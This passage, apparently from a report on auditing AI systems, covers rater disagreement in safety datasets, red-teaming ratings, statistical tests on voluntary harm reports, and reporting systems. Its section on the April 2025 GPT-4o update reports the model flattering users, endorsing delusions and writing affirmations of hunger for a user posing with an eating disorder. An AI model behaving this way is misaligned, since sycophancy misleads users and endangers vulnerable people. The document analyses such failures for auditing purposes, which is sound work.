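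A company can estimate this loss by drawing a random sample of rejected reports and having different people review them without knowing the first decision. A sample of 90 would contain about three lost faults on average, but would have roughly a one in twenty chance of containing none. The new reviewers also need to differ from the old ones in relevant ways. If the first group rejected a report because none of them understood an insult, a second group with the same background would probably reject it again.

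WeAudit's report form lets users mark a problem as concerning their own identity or a community they know. One practitioner said their team would give marked reports more weight. A company could also use the mark to choose who reviews a report a second time, or compare the rejection rates of marked and unmarked reports. A higher rejection rate for marked reports would be a good reason to check more of them, though it would not prove that the reviewers were wrong.

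## When disagreement is itself a finding

Reviewers who discard a report because most people disagree with it reason that an audit is meant to establish a fact, so if two auditors disagree about that fact, at least one must be wrong. They treat wrong judgments as noise that the organiser should remove or let a majority outvote.

Treating disagreement as a sign of error works well for prices. If Instacart's app showed a shopper eggs at $3.99 and the shopper wrote down $4.79, the record is wrong, and a screenshot will prove it. Even then, disagreement shows only that somebody made a mistake, not who made it. If nine volunteers misread a confusing page and the tenth reads it correctly, a majority vote removes the only right answer.

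Whether an image demeans a group of people is harder to decide. This question may also have one right answer that some people fail to see, but no screenshot can settle it, and an organiser who treats the majority view as the answer has taken a side. Two people may also disagree because they are answering different questions. One may be judging whether the image would hurt the people it depicts, and the other whether the search engine is to blame for showing it.

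An organiser can often replace a disputed question with one that has a single answer, such as what share of disabled users, and what share of other users, find the image demeaning. The audit then measures the disagreement, so removing it would make the result less accurate. Careless answers are still noise, because they don't reflect what anyone thinks.

### The case for keeping dissent

Some dissenters know something that the majority doesn't. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from DICES, a dataset of chatbot conversations rated for safety by an unusually large number of people. A user suggested looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully promised to be there when the user returned. Of 104 American raters, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Sixteen of the 23 Black raters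 called it unsafe, but only 9 of the 25 white raters did.

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, point out that most annotation tasks use only three to five raters per conversation. If an organiser drew five of these white raters at random, a majority would call the conversation unsafe 23 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for five of the Black raters. Either way, the organiser would get a verdict with no sign that it depended on who was recruited.

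The numbers alone are weaker evidence than they look. If race had nothing to do with the answers, a gap this large would still arise about one time in 40. The same people rated 350 conversations, so chance could produce as many as eight or nine such gaps, and Homan and colleagues chose this one as an illustration. The subject makes it convincing, because they can point to generations of racial violence as a reason Black raters would react differently.

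Other dissenters have the same information as the majority but different values. DeVos and colleagues, who warned that apparent noise may be a sign that the truth is contested, add that people who define bias differently want incompatible fixes. Whoever designs an audit platform therefore has to decide whose values take priority, and using a filter is a less visible way of deciding.

Not every audit should keep every report. Suppose a woman who has had a miscarriage reports that her feed showed her baby products for a week, and 200 other users check their feeds and find nothing similar. Her log is enough to show that this happened to her, but hers is one case in 201 when the claim is about how often it happens.

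Wu and Xian value a single user's report but also promise to filter out noise. Their tool could do both if it kept that user's log and filtered only the totals it uses to estimate rates. The two aims would conflict if the filter also decided which reports a developer reads. Wu and Xian don't explain how their filter would work, so either is possible.

### Could a campaign manufacture a finding?

If any difference between users may be signal, an organiser can never discount a report, and a campaign can create a finding by submitting enough reports. Suppose 200 ordinary users fill in an open form about a chatbot's answer, and 40 (20 per cent) call it politically biased. A campaign then persuades 100 supporters to say the same. The share rises to 140 out of 300, or 47 per cent, although none of the original 200 users has changed their answer.

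People can defend dissent without treating every difference as possible signal. They only have to deny that disagreement proves error, and the organiser can still look for error in other ways. A forged screenshot should be rejected even if many people submit it. The organiser can also look for signs of careless work. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 people who rated one set of conversations, including some who worked suspiciously fast and some who gave every conversation the same label.

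Removing people for disagreeing is riskier. When Homan and colleagues prepared the DICES ratings for analysis, they flagged raters partly for disagreeing unusually often with others, and inspected each flagged rater's answers before removing anyone. Without that inspection, the criterion would catch both people who click at random and raters who consistently recognise a harm that others miss. Dawid and Skene's method carries the same risk because it estimates reliability from agreement.

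The best defence against a campaign is for the auditor to choose who answers. If the chatbot has a million users and 100 of them belong to the campaign, a random sample of 200 users will almost certainly include none of the campaigners. The campaigners may be sincere and right about the chatbot, so their reports can still lead an auditor to a real fault. But the number of reports doesn't show how many users share their opinion.

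### Tests for meaningful disagreement

An organiser can check a disagreement in four ways, each of which can mislead if used alone.

| Test | Points to error | Points to real disagreement | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the same person about the same case later | Many people change their answers | Most people give the same answer | A stable misunderstanding passes, and honest ambivalence fails |
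| Compare groups | Membership doesn't predict the judgment | Membership predicts it | A group can share a misreading, and values can divide people within every group |
| Ask for reasons | The reasons don't match the case | The reasons cite a word, image or omission that others can find | People can copy reasons or invent them afterwards |
| Ask new participants | The pattern disappears | The pattern returns | The same instructions can prime both sets of people |

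A campaign could pass the first three tests, because its members can give consistent answers, belong to an identifiable group and can all paste in the same well-argued paragraph. It would have much more trouble passing a test that uses new participants whom the audit organiser picks at random.

*GRASP* (2023) compares groups by dividing the agreement among a group's members by their agreement with people outside it. A ratio well above 1 suggests a shared perspective. In one dataset, raters aged 18 to 30 from one world region scored 0.063 for agreement with each other and 0.100 for agreement with outsiders, a ratio of about 0.63, so an organiser would have been wrong to treat them as having a single view.

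When new participants join, the cases have to stay the same. Homan and colleagues did this in the first two phases of their data collection, when two pools of 96 people, with only 13 in common, rated the same 990 conversations. In the third phase, a third pool rated 350 different conversations. Between the first phase and the third, South Asian raters' estimated chance of calling a conversation safe fell from 63 to 11 per cent. Because both the people and the conversations had changed, either could explain the drop.

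### Wavering and steady disagreement

A single round of answers cannot show whether people would give the same answers again. Suppose 100 people look at an image and 70 call it harmful. They may all be wavering, each with a 70 per cent chance of saying "harmful" each time they are asked. Or 70 may be convinced that it is harmful and 30 convinced that it isn't. If everyone answers again a month later, the total will be about 70–30 in both cases. But if they are all wavering, about 42 will have changed their answer, 21 in each direction, whereas nobody will have changed if they are all convinced.

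*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses this difference to remove wavering before measuring disagreement. It defines a person's primary label as the answer they would give most often if they judged the same case repeatedly and attentively, without remembering their earlier answers. The method estimates how many people have each primary label, but not which people.

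It starts with *r*, the share of repeated judgments in which people contradict themselves. If each answer has a probability *f* of departing from the primary label, a contradiction occurs when exactly one of the two answers departs:

*r* = 2*f*(1 − *f*)

Solving this for *f* gives

*f* = (1 − √(1 − 2*r*)) / 2

The method then corrects the observed split. If a share *p* of people called the image harmful, the share whose primary label is "harmful" is

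*p*\* = (*p* − *f*) / (1 − 2*f*)

with any negative result set to zero. The table applies these formulas to the same 70–30 split.

| The 100 people | Number who change their answer | *f* | Estimated split in primary labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All waver | 42 | 0.30 | 100–0 |
| Most are steady | 18 | 0.10 | 75–25 |
| All are convinced | 0 | 0 | 70–30 |

The 30 dissenting answers are noise if everyone is unsure but leans towards "harmful", but if everyone is sure of their answer, filtering out those 30 would discard people's considered opinions.

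Finally, the method draws labels at random from the corrected split, ideally at least ten per case, and scores a classifier against them. The classifier gets credit in proportion to the share of people who would agree with it, rather than full credit for matching the majority.

Gordon and colleagues applied this method to 1.8 million online comments from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, each rated for toxicity by 4 to 10 people. On a common measure where 0.5 is guesswork and 1.0 is perfect, the score of a hypothetical program that always gives the majority's answer fell from 1.0 to 0.73 when they compared it with people's estimated primary labels. In a dataset of adult web pages, a similar program agreed with 79.1 per cent of the raw labels and 79.5 per cent of the corrected ones, so very little of that disagreement came from raters wavering. When the task was to label the meaning of a word in a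 sentence, where opinion matters much less, the corrected figure was 99.7 per cent.

The formula is easier to trust than the paper's worked example. The example starts with a 60–40 split and an *f* of 0.176. The formula gives about 65–35 for these values, but the paper reports 54 and 28 per cent, with the other 18 per cent discarded. This makes little practical difference, because the labels that were kept split about 66–34.

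A more serious weakness is that few datasets contain enough repeated judgments of each case, so the method pools cases with similar splits and assumes that people waver equally on all of them. Suppose that everyone wavers in half of the 70–30 cases and everyone is convinced in the other half. The pooled *r* is 0.21, and the method estimates a split of about 76–24 for every case. This understates dissent in the cases where people are convinced and reports dissent that doesn't exist in the cases where they waver.

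Gordon and colleagues checked the method on 577 comments that some people had rated at least three times, using each person's most frequent answer as the standard. The correction moved measured accuracy only 27 per cent of the way towards that standard. The researchers also acknowledge that a person who changes their answer is not always making a mistake. A fact-checker, for example, may give different answers depending on which part of an article they focus on, and be content with either.

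### A hundred raters for each conversation

Large, balanced panels can show whether opinions differ between groups. For the more balanced of the two DICES datasets, Aroyo and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of raters in 12 groups, one for each combination of three age bands and four racial or ethnic groups. After quality checks, 104 raters remained, all of whom had rated 350 conversations in which testers tried to provoke a chatbot. They answered 16 safety questions about each conversation, on subjects such as harm, unfair bias and misinformation. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, the conversation counted as unsafe in that rater's judgment.

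Just over 60 per cent of the ratings were "safe", 33 per cent "unsafe" and 6 per cent "unsure". In-house safety experts disagreed with the crowd's majority rating on 34 per cent of the conversations. In most of these cases (30 per cent of all conversations), the expert said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe". A majority vote would therefore have dismissed many of the experts' concerns, even though the crowd was deliberately diverse. The experts write the rating guidelines, so part of the gap may come from their knowledge of company policy.

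Which group of raters agreed with each other most depends on the measure. It was Latine raters by one measure and white raters by two others. Aroyo and colleagues say more work is needed to separate sincere disagreement from rater error and poor task design.

Homan and colleagues analysed these ratings together with those of the 990 earlier conversations, for a total of 252 raters in the United States and India. Their model gives each rater and each conversation a separate baseline:

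rating = overall level + rater's baseline + conversation's baseline + demographic effects + random error

This reduces the risk of mistaking a few strict raters for a group difference. Race or ethnicity alone had no clear effect on the ratings for most groups, but there were effects when it was combined with gender. The model estimates that East Asian women were 53.5 per cent less likely than white men to rate a conversation unsafe, whereas South Asian women were more likely than white raters to give an answer other than "safe". The paper also reports a strong effect of age, but its direction is unclear because older raters gave fewer "safe" ratings according to the text and fewer "unsafe" ones according to a caption.

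The lynching example is consistent with the lack of a clear average effect of race, because Black and white raters may disagree sharply about a few conversations and agree about most others. Homan and colleagues describe how to let the effect of race vary between conversations, but the main models they report don't do this. An organiser who looked only at the averages could conclude that race was irrelevant and see no need to recruit Black raters.

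### Matched raters and an arbitrator

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, collected ratings along with the reasons for them, which can reveal what a rating cannot. STAR is a method Google researchers developed for red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make an AI system misbehave. In January 2024, 225 people held 8,360 conversations with a language model, each aimed at making it break one rule of a safety policy. When a conversation targeted hate speech or stereotypes about a particular group, members of that group judged the result.

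Two annotators rated each conversation on a four-point scale from "definitely not broken" to "definitely broken" and explained their ratings. If the ratings were two or more points apart, an arbitrator read both explanations and gave a third rating with reasons. The researchers kept all three ratings.

People outside the targeted group also judged some of the conversations. Members of the group said the model had broken the hate speech rule in 50 per cent of cases, compared with 41 per cent for outsiders. For stereotypes, the figures were 44 and 41 per cent, a difference that chance could easily explain. The paper gives the outsiders' combined rate as 30 per cent in the text and 39 per cent in a table. Neither fits two separate rates of 41 per cent, so the separate figures are safer to use.

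Weidinger and colleagues describe the matched ratings as more sensitive. But group members might also flag more because they have a lower threshold for harm, as Ana had compared with Ben. Only 17 per cent of these conversations had ratings from both members and outsiders, so the comparison is largely between different conversations.

The written explanations are better evidence that the two sides saw different things. Members more often objected to indirect references to their group and to "positive" stereotypes, while outsiders more often objected when the model did not challenge a user's offensive remark. If members simply had a lower threshold for objecting, they would have objected more in both situations. But the researchers drew these patterns from a sample they read by hand, and they present them only as hints.

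The explanations also revealed disagreements that clearer instructions could have prevented. Annotators disagreed about whether a harmful stereotype in a fictional story broke the rule, and whether to blame the model when the user had tricked it. An organiser who saw only the ratings could have mistaken either dispute for a difference in values.

Arbitration misses some conflicts. If one annotator chooses "probably broken" and the other "probably not broken", their ratings are only one point apart, so no arbitrator sees the case even though the verdicts are opposite. Weidinger and colleagues found that arbitrators weighed both annotators' reasons carefully, but did not test whether the arbitrators' conclusions were more accurate than an average of the ratings.

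### How community auditors reason

In *Beyond Bias Detection* (Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), 110 people recruited through the website Prolific assessed AI systems that a government might use, for example to allocate public housing. Each participant judged up to three of 13 scenarios. They rated how risky a mistake would be on a scale from 1 to 5, identified groups that the system might harm, and chose which group the designers should put first.

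The participants rated systems differently, giving an average of 4.33 to one that detects immigration fraud and 3.20 to one that optimises renewable energy production. Their ratings also rose with the researchers' scores for severity, but only by 0.14 points for each step on a five-point scale. In 81.5 per cent of responses, they named at least one group that the researchers considered at risk, although on average they found only about half of the expected groups.

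Differences between people accounted for about 37 per cent of the variation in risk ratings. Jackson and colleagues interpret this as "principled subjectivity", meaning that people apply stable values while adapting to each case. But the figure would be the same if some people habitually chose high numbers and others low ones. No participant judged the same scenario twice, so the study cannot show whether they would make the same judgment again.

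Gender, age, income, education and minority status did not significantly predict the risk ratings. In the study by Kingsley and colleagues, by contrast, people of marginalised genders and sexual orientations rated skewed image searches as more harmful. The tasks were different, and with 110 participants Jackson's group could have missed a moderate effect. All the participants had seen sample answers from Eric, a fictional social worker concerned with housing insecurity and barriers to employment, which may have made their judgments more alike.

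Agreement deserves as much scrutiny as disagreement. In the same study, 90 per cent of participants agreed that AI should consider people's needs and well-being. An organiser who had asked only that question would have reported a near-consensus, yet 49.5 per cent also agreed that an algorithm should pursue only its main goals, without considering those needs. If the same people answered both questions, at least 39 per cent agreed with both statements. Jackson and colleagues suggest that some participants may not have been sure what "main goals" meant.

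## Estimating harm from voluntary reports

An organiser who recruits a panel knows how many people looked at an answer and saw nothing wrong with it. A company that reads complaints doesn't, because people rarely write in to say that nothing happened. Most people who have a bad experience don't write in either. Complaints can still reveal a fault, but using them to estimate how many people it harmed, or which people, requires understanding how harms come to be reported.

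### From harm to report

Before a harm reaches a company's records, the user has to notice it, attribute it to the system, and bother to report it. Leaving aside false reports,

reports = users × share harmed × share who notice × share who attribute × share who report

where each of the last three is a share of the people left after the step before.

Suppose a chatbot has a million users, and every month a fault gives one in 10,000 of them a shocking answer. That makes 100 cases a month. At first, half of these users realise that something is wrong, half of those blame the chatbot, and a fifth of those report it, so the company gets five reports. Then a newspaper covers the fault. Readers now know what to look for, what to blame and where to complain, and the three shares rise to 80, 90 and 70 per cent. The next month's 100 cases produce about 50 reports, ten times as many, although the chatbot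 behaves as before.

A far more common fault can attract less attention. Suppose the same chatbot gives one user in 100 slightly wrong advice about a tax deduction. This harms 10,000 people, but if a tenth of them notice, a tenth of those blame the chatbot and a tenth of those report it, the company gets ten reports. If the company ranked faults by the number of complaints after the news story, it would put the rarer one first. That might be the right order if the shocking answer is much more dangerous, but the number of complaints doesn't show whether it is.

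### The ChatGPT complaints of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with almost anything they wrote. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that it supported even delusions and destructive ideas. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released the update on April 24 and 25, and by Sunday, April 27, it was clear something was wrong. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

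The complaints revealed sycophancy that OpenAI's own tests had missed. The automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched the update because of the positive signals from users.

User feedback had probably also helped to cause the fault. The update trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and OpenAI believes this favoured agreeable answers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up shows only that someone liked an answer, and people often like praise. Collecting more ratings would not have helped, because users tended to err in the same direction.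 Written complaints are also voluntary, but users can explain in them what is wrong with an answer that many people liked.

The complaints could not show how often ChatGPT gave dangerous answers. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a case, reported by Bloomberg, in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger for a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for them. This is good evidence that ChatGPT could give such answers, but because the user set out to get one, it is little evidence of how many people with eating disorders received one.

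Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) argue in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that examples of sycophancy were unusually well suited to spreading online because the problem seemed to affect everyone, anyone could reproduce it, and the results were often funny or alarming. Likes and retweets served as a rough count of how many people recognised the problem. A fault that affects a small group, or that doesn't fit in a screenshot, is much less likely to be noticed.

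Dai, Raji and colleagues compare these complaints with Reddit threads from about the same time, in which people described relatives who had developed "spiritual delusions" over long conversations with ChatGPT. Many of these cases had been going on for weeks, so the late-April update could not fully explain them, and simply rolling it back would not have fixed them. They suspect OpenAI also responded less decisively because Reddit presents individual stories, which are weaker evidence of a pattern than thousands of similar posts.

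Timing also helped, because complaints that surge within days of a release point to the change that caused them. By contrast, the overlapping changes to Claude Code a year later took weeks to untangle. The dates still need checking, since Dai, Raji and colleagues place the update in the third week of April, a few days earlier than OpenAI does, and any complaint from before April 24 must have been about an older version.

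### Comparing shares of reports with shares of users

Voluntary reports are better suited to comparing harm between groups than to estimating how often harm occurs. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) develops a test of whether a system harms some group of users more than average. The test needs only each group's share of the reports and its share of the users.

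The reporting rate is the share of people in a group who submit a report, whether or not the system harmed them. If a group makes up 20 per cent of users and 35 per cent of reports, its reporting rate is 35/20, or 1.75, times the overall rate. A group's reporting rate is also its rate of harm multiplied by its number of reports per harm. Therefore

share of reports / share of users = relative risk × relative reports per harm

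Relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate, and relative reports per harm is the group's number of reports per harm divided by the average number. Suppose the auditor is willing to assume that this second ratio is at most 1.25. Then

relative risk ≥ 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4

For example, suppose a system has 100,000 users, of whom 20,000 belong to the group, and it has harmed 5,000 users. The auditor receives 1,000 reports, or 0.2 per harm, and 350 of them come from the group. If group members file at most 0.25 reports per harm, or 1.25 times the average rate, then at least 1,400 of them were harmed. That is at least 7 per cent of the group, compared with 5 per cent of all users. The auditor doesn't need to know how many users were harmed in total, because with the same 1.25 limit, any total gives the same minimum ratio of 1.4.

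The average includes the group itself, so the group's risk differs more from everyone else's than from the average. In the example, 3,600 of the other 80,000 users (4.5 per cent) suffered harm, so the group's risk is about 1.56 times theirs.

The limit of 1.25 is an assumption that no one can check from the reports. If members of the group file 1.75 times as many reports per harm as the average user, their 350 reports come from 1,000 harms, and their risk is the same as everyone else's. False reports count too, so a group that often reports harmless cases has a high number of reports per harm.

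### Testing as the reports arrive

Reports arrive one at a time, and whoever runs the database will want to raise an alarm as soon as there is enough evidence. An ordinary significance test doesn't allow for repeated checks. If an analyst tests at the 5 per cent level ten times as data accumulate, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 19 per cent, and an analyst who never stops checking will eventually raise one.

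Dai, Gradu and colleagues avoid this with a test that works like a series of bets. The analyst first chooses a factor, such as 1.75, and tries to disprove the hypothesis that the group's share of reports is no more than that multiple of its share of users. For a group with 20 per cent of users, the largest share allowed under this hypothesis is *q* = 0.35. The analyst starts with one imaginary dollar and bets that the next report will come from the group. Once it arrives,

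new wealth = old wealth × (1 + *λ*(*x* − *q*))

where *x* is 1 if the report came from the group and 0 if it didn't, and *λ*, between 0 and 1, is the size of the bet.

With *λ* = 0.5, a report from the group multiplies the analyst's wealth by 1.325, and any other report multiplies it by 0.825. If exactly 35 per cent of reports come from the group, the average multiplier is 0.35 × 1.325 + 0.65 × 0.825 = 1, so the bets are fair. A player who starts with one dollar and makes only fair bets has at most a 10 per cent chance of ever reaching ten dollars, however long the game lasts. The analyst can therefore check after every report and raise an alarm at ten dollars, with at most a 10 per cent risk of a false alarm.

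If half the reports come from the group, wealth typically reaches ten dollars after about 52 reports. The actual method adjusts the size of the bet after each report, using only the reports already received, so the bet is larger when the evidence is strong.

An analyst who tests many groups has to keep the total risk of a false alarm at 10 per cent. With 115 groups, each group gets its own series of bets, and the wealth from those bets has to reach 1,150 dollars instead of ten. Because wealth grows by multiplication, this takes about 158 reports in the example, only three times as many as for a single group. The groups can overlap, so the analyst can test women, people over 65, and women over 65 at the same time.

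The researchers compared the betting test with two simpler tests that count a group's reports and raise an alarm when the count crosses a rising threshold. The first test's guarantee holds for any number of reports, while the second uses an approximation that becomes accurate only as reports accumulate.

### The vaccine trial

The first trial used the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which collects voluntary reports from patients and mandatory ones from manufacturers and health professionals. In 2021, doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid-19 vaccination. Later studies confirmed that the risk was concentrated among young men. Dai, Gradu and colleagues replayed the myocarditis reports in the order VAERS received them, testing 29 groups defined by age and sex.

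With a factor of 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on March 23. It flagged boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on May 8. With a factor of 3, it flagged the older group after 80 reports. The approximate counting test was faster at a factor of 2, needing 34 reports, while the stricter one needed 69. The order of arrival also mattered, and when the researchers shuffled the reports 100 times, the betting test flagged some group within the first 100 reports in about 80 of the trials.

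The test therefore pointed to the right group early, but formally the alarm supports only a modest conclusion. The factor of 2 came from an assumption that people without myocarditis, in any group, reported it at no more than twice the overall reporting rate. Under that assumption, false reports alone could not have produced the alarm, so some of the young men must have had myocarditis. But some cases occur in every large group without any vaccine, and the researchers did not compare the reports with that background rate. They also chose myocarditis knowing that it was a real problem, whereas in early 2021 someone would have had to pick it out from many possible side effects.

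The shares of vaccinated people in each group were also estimates. The available data gave coverage separately by age and by sex, so the researchers multiplied the two to get figures for young men. They also treated the shares as fixed, although the mix of people getting vaccinated changed as more age groups became eligible.

### The mortgage trial

For the second trial, the researchers used data on 183,000 US mortgage applicants from 2019. They defined harm as the denial of a loan to someone whose debts were at a healthy level relative to income. No database of complaints existed, so they simulated one under three reporting patterns:

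- In the first pattern, applicants with healthier finances reported more often. The chance that a denied applicant reported was 90 per cent for those with healthy debts, 50 per cent for manageable debts, 30 per cent for unmanageable debts and 10 per cent for applicants who were struggling.
- In the second, every denied applicant reported.
- In the third, applicants with weaker finances reported more often, with chances of 10, 50, 70 and 90 per cent.

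They tested 115 combinations of race, sex and age. The table gives the number of reports before the betting test raised its first alarm, with the true relative risk of the group it flagged in brackets. Each figure is an average over 100 random orderings.

| Factor | Healthier finances report more | Everyone denied reports | Weaker finances report more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 (1.70) | 519 (1.65) | 403 (1.65) |
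| 1.4 | 1,542 (1.77) | 1,073 (1.72) | 718 (1.68) |
| 1.6 | 4,157 (1.82) | 2,714 (1.75) | 1,688 (1.71) |
| 1.8 | 16,425 (1.98) | 9,977 (1.89) | 4,629 (1.76) |

(In the slowest case, one of the 100 trials produced no alarm within 40,000 reports.)

Groups were flagged soonest when applicants with weak finances did most of the reporting, but this was also the least helpful reporting pattern. Some groups quickly became over-represented, partly for reasons unrelated to the harm under study, and the groups flagged tended to be less severely harmed. A quick flag therefore does not indicate strong evidence. When the factor was raised from 1.2 to 1.8, the flagged groups were somewhat more severely harmed, but flagging them required between 11 and 26 times as many reports.

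The approximate counting test was much faster. At a factor of 1.2, it needed 85, 69 and 60 reports under the three patterns, with true relative risks of 1.62, 1.59 and 1.50. The stricter counting test needed 2,002, 1,546 and 1,065 reports, with true relative risks of 1.67, 1.60 and 1.53. At a factor of 1.8, the stricter test never raised an alarm under the first pattern.

The paper gives what looks like a misprinted true relative risk of 1.05 for the approximate test at a factor of 1.6, when people with weaker finances report more. Under the same reporting pattern, the test's values at the other three factors are 1.50, 1.47 and 1.58, and every other value in the results lies between 1.47 and 1.98. A value of 1.05 is possible, because this pattern can make a group over-represented even if its risk is average. But at 1.6 the test would have had to select much less harmed groups than it did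 at 1.4 or 1.8. A value around 1.5 is more likely, though only rerunning the researchers' code could confirm it.

The flagged groups all had relative risks well above 1.2, the level the researchers wanted to detect, but the test guaranteed this level in only one of the 12 cases in the table. Under the three patterns, the highest number of reports per harm in any group was 1.4, 2.3 and 2.7 times the average. To guarantee a relative risk of at least 1.2 for every group, the factor had to be at least 1.2 times these values, or 1.68, 2.76 and 3.24. Only the factor of 1.8 under the first pattern was high enough. In the other cases, the flagged groups' risks were probably high because groups with many denials of any kind also had many denials of applicants with healthy finances, which might not be true in another dataset.

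The definition of harm also makes the results hard to interpret as discrimination. A group's rate of harm is the share of all its applicants who were financially healthy and were turned down. Suppose lenders reject 10 per cent of financially healthy applicants from every group. If 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of another are financially healthy, their rates of harm are 6 and 4 per cent, even though the lenders treated equally healthy applicants alike. To test for unequal treatment, an analyst would need each group's share of the financially healthy applicants instead of its share of all applicants.

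### Where the comparison fails

The test depends on accurate user shares. If the group in the earlier example makes up 25 per cent of users instead of 20, its 35 per cent of reports is 1.4 times its share of users, and the lower limit on its relative risk falls from 1.4 to 1.12. A company usually knows more about its users than an outsider does, but it may not know their race or whether they have a disability. An auditor also has to decide whether to base the shares on the number of users or the amount of use. If young men hold twice as many conversations with a chatbot as other users, they may suffer more harm per person but no more per conversation.

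Reporting behaviour is harder to learn than user shares, but a survey can help. Suppose a company with a million users has received 500 reports of a fault. It asks 5,000 randomly chosen users whether they experienced the fault, and 50 say yes. This suggests that about 10,000 users experienced it, or 20 for each report, with a range of roughly 14 to 26 after allowing for sampling error. Surveying each group separately would show whether some groups report more readily than others. However, if a fault affects only one user in 10,000, a survey of 5,000 people would probably find nobody who experienced it. The survey also relies on people having noticed the fault.

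A campaign can set off an alarm by sending reports in a group's name, just as it can inflate the results of an open form. The betting test does not prevent this, because its guarantee covers only alarms that arise by chance when each report has a probability of at most *q* of coming from the group.

A harm that affects every group equally raises no alarm, because each group's share of reports stays the same even if every group sends three times as many. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o seemed to affect all kinds of users, so comparing men with women or young people with old would probably have missed it. But groups don't have to be demographic. Dai, Gradu and colleagues suggest that a medicine regulator could group patients by the batch they received. A company could similarly group users by software version. During a staged rollout, the test could raise an alarm if 10 per cent of users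 had the new version but sent 40 per cent of the complaints about flattery.

### What duplicate reports reveal

Under some conditions, the reports themselves contain evidence about how readily people report. When city residents report hazards such as fallen trees and potholes, a neighbourhood with few reports might have few hazards, or its residents might report few of them. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022) studied this problem in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*.

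Their solution uses repeated reports of the same incident. The first report shows that the incident exists. If many more people report it before the city deals with it, residents probably report such incidents quickly. If nobody else does, the first report may have come only after a long delay. In the simplest version, people report an existing incident at random moments, at an average of *λ* reports per day, and the estimate is

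*λ* = reports after the first / days between the first report and the end of observation

summed over all incidents of the same type. The average wait for a first report is then 1/*λ* days, and the chance that nobody reports an incident lasting *T* days is e^(−*λT*).

Suppose the city observes incidents in two neighbourhoods, for a total of 1,000 days after first reports in each. It receives 50 further reports in one and 150 in the other, so *λ* is 0.05 and 0.15 per day, and the average waits are 20 days and about 7 days. If every incident lasts 20 days, residents never report 37 per cent of incidents in the first neighbourhood and 5 per cent in the second. With 100 reported incidents in each, the true numbers would be about 158 and 105. A city that counted only reported incidents would conclude that the neighbourhoods had the same number.

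Liu and colleagues applied a more detailed version to 223,416 requests about New York's street trees. They removed repeat reports by the same caller and stopped counting when the city inspected or worked on the tree, or after 100 days. They estimated that a typical hazardous tree was first reported after 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 in Queens. Damage to roots or pavements, which is harder to spot, took 111 days in Manhattan and 221 in Queens. Some neighbourhoods reported three times as fast as others, and areas with higher incomes, more college graduates and more white residents tended to report faster. These areas had, if anything, slightly fewer reported incidents per tree, so raw counts would not have reliably shown how quickly residents reported problems.

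The comparison between areas is more reliable than the exact delay estimates. To fit the data, the model had to assume that about two-thirds of incidents would get no further reports during the period, whatever their *λ*, and the published delays do not account for this. The researchers also checked their method against storms, whose dates are known. In Chicago, as in New York, people reported urgent incidents such as open fire hydrants fastest, but some of the links with neighbourhood characteristics differed between the two cities.

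The method needs incidents that several people can encounter and report independently, and an organisation that records which reports concern the same incident. Liu and colleagues say it suits potholes but not bed bugs in a private flat. Most chatbot conversations are also a poor fit, because only one person sees the answer. The method is more promising for faults that many people see, such as a self-driving car blocking a street, a false AI-written summary shown to everyone who runs the same search, or a deepfake advertisement in public view.

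Liu and colleagues also mention bug reports on the code-sharing site GitHub as a suitable use. A thousand people may each report the same bug in Claude Code. If the analyst treats the bug as the incident, *λ* measures how quickly users report such bugs. This could show that bugs affecting one group of users take longer to be reported, but it would not show how many people each bug harmed.

Publicity would make the estimate unreliable. If 30 people report a bug because they read about it in the same thread, their reports are not independent, and an analyst using the method would conclude that users report such bugs very quickly and miss few of them. The analyst could reduce this problem by counting only reports from before the thread appeared, or by asking each person how they learned of the bug.

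### Reporting systems for AI

Dai, Raji and colleagues propose permanent reporting systems built for AI, which they call aggregated individual reporting. People affected by a particular AI system report specific experiences with it, an administrator combines the reports over time to learn how the AI behaves, and certain results lead to action. As of June 2026, the researchers knew of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

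Existing databases usually lack at least one of these parts. The AI Incident Database mostly collects news events about many different systems, so it cannot show how any one system usually behaves. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank, which must respond. This process can help the individual customer but is not designed to find patterns across complaints. VAERS staff, by contrast, look for side effects that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine.

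The administrator's position affects what a reporting system can find. A developer such as OpenAI knows when it changed a model and can reverse the change, but it can also ignore or hide the results. An outside organisation can put pressure on the developer but may know little beyond what the reports contain, and may run out of money. A customer of the developer, such as a hospital, cannot change the product but can change how its staff use it.

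One example from Dai, Raji and colleagues is a hospital system that collected clinicians' feedback on an AI scribe, a program that drafts notes from medical appointments. Researchers grouped the written comments by topic and, in preliminary results, found kinds of error that could affect patient safety. If researchers found, for instance, that the scribe makes mistakes about medicines taken on a schedule, the hospital could warn its doctors and inform the developer. But clinicians differed in how they gave feedback, and the analysis did not correct for this, so a large group of comments did not necessarily mean a common error. The hospital could estimate how often errors occur by having clinicians check a random sample of notes against recordings of the appointments.

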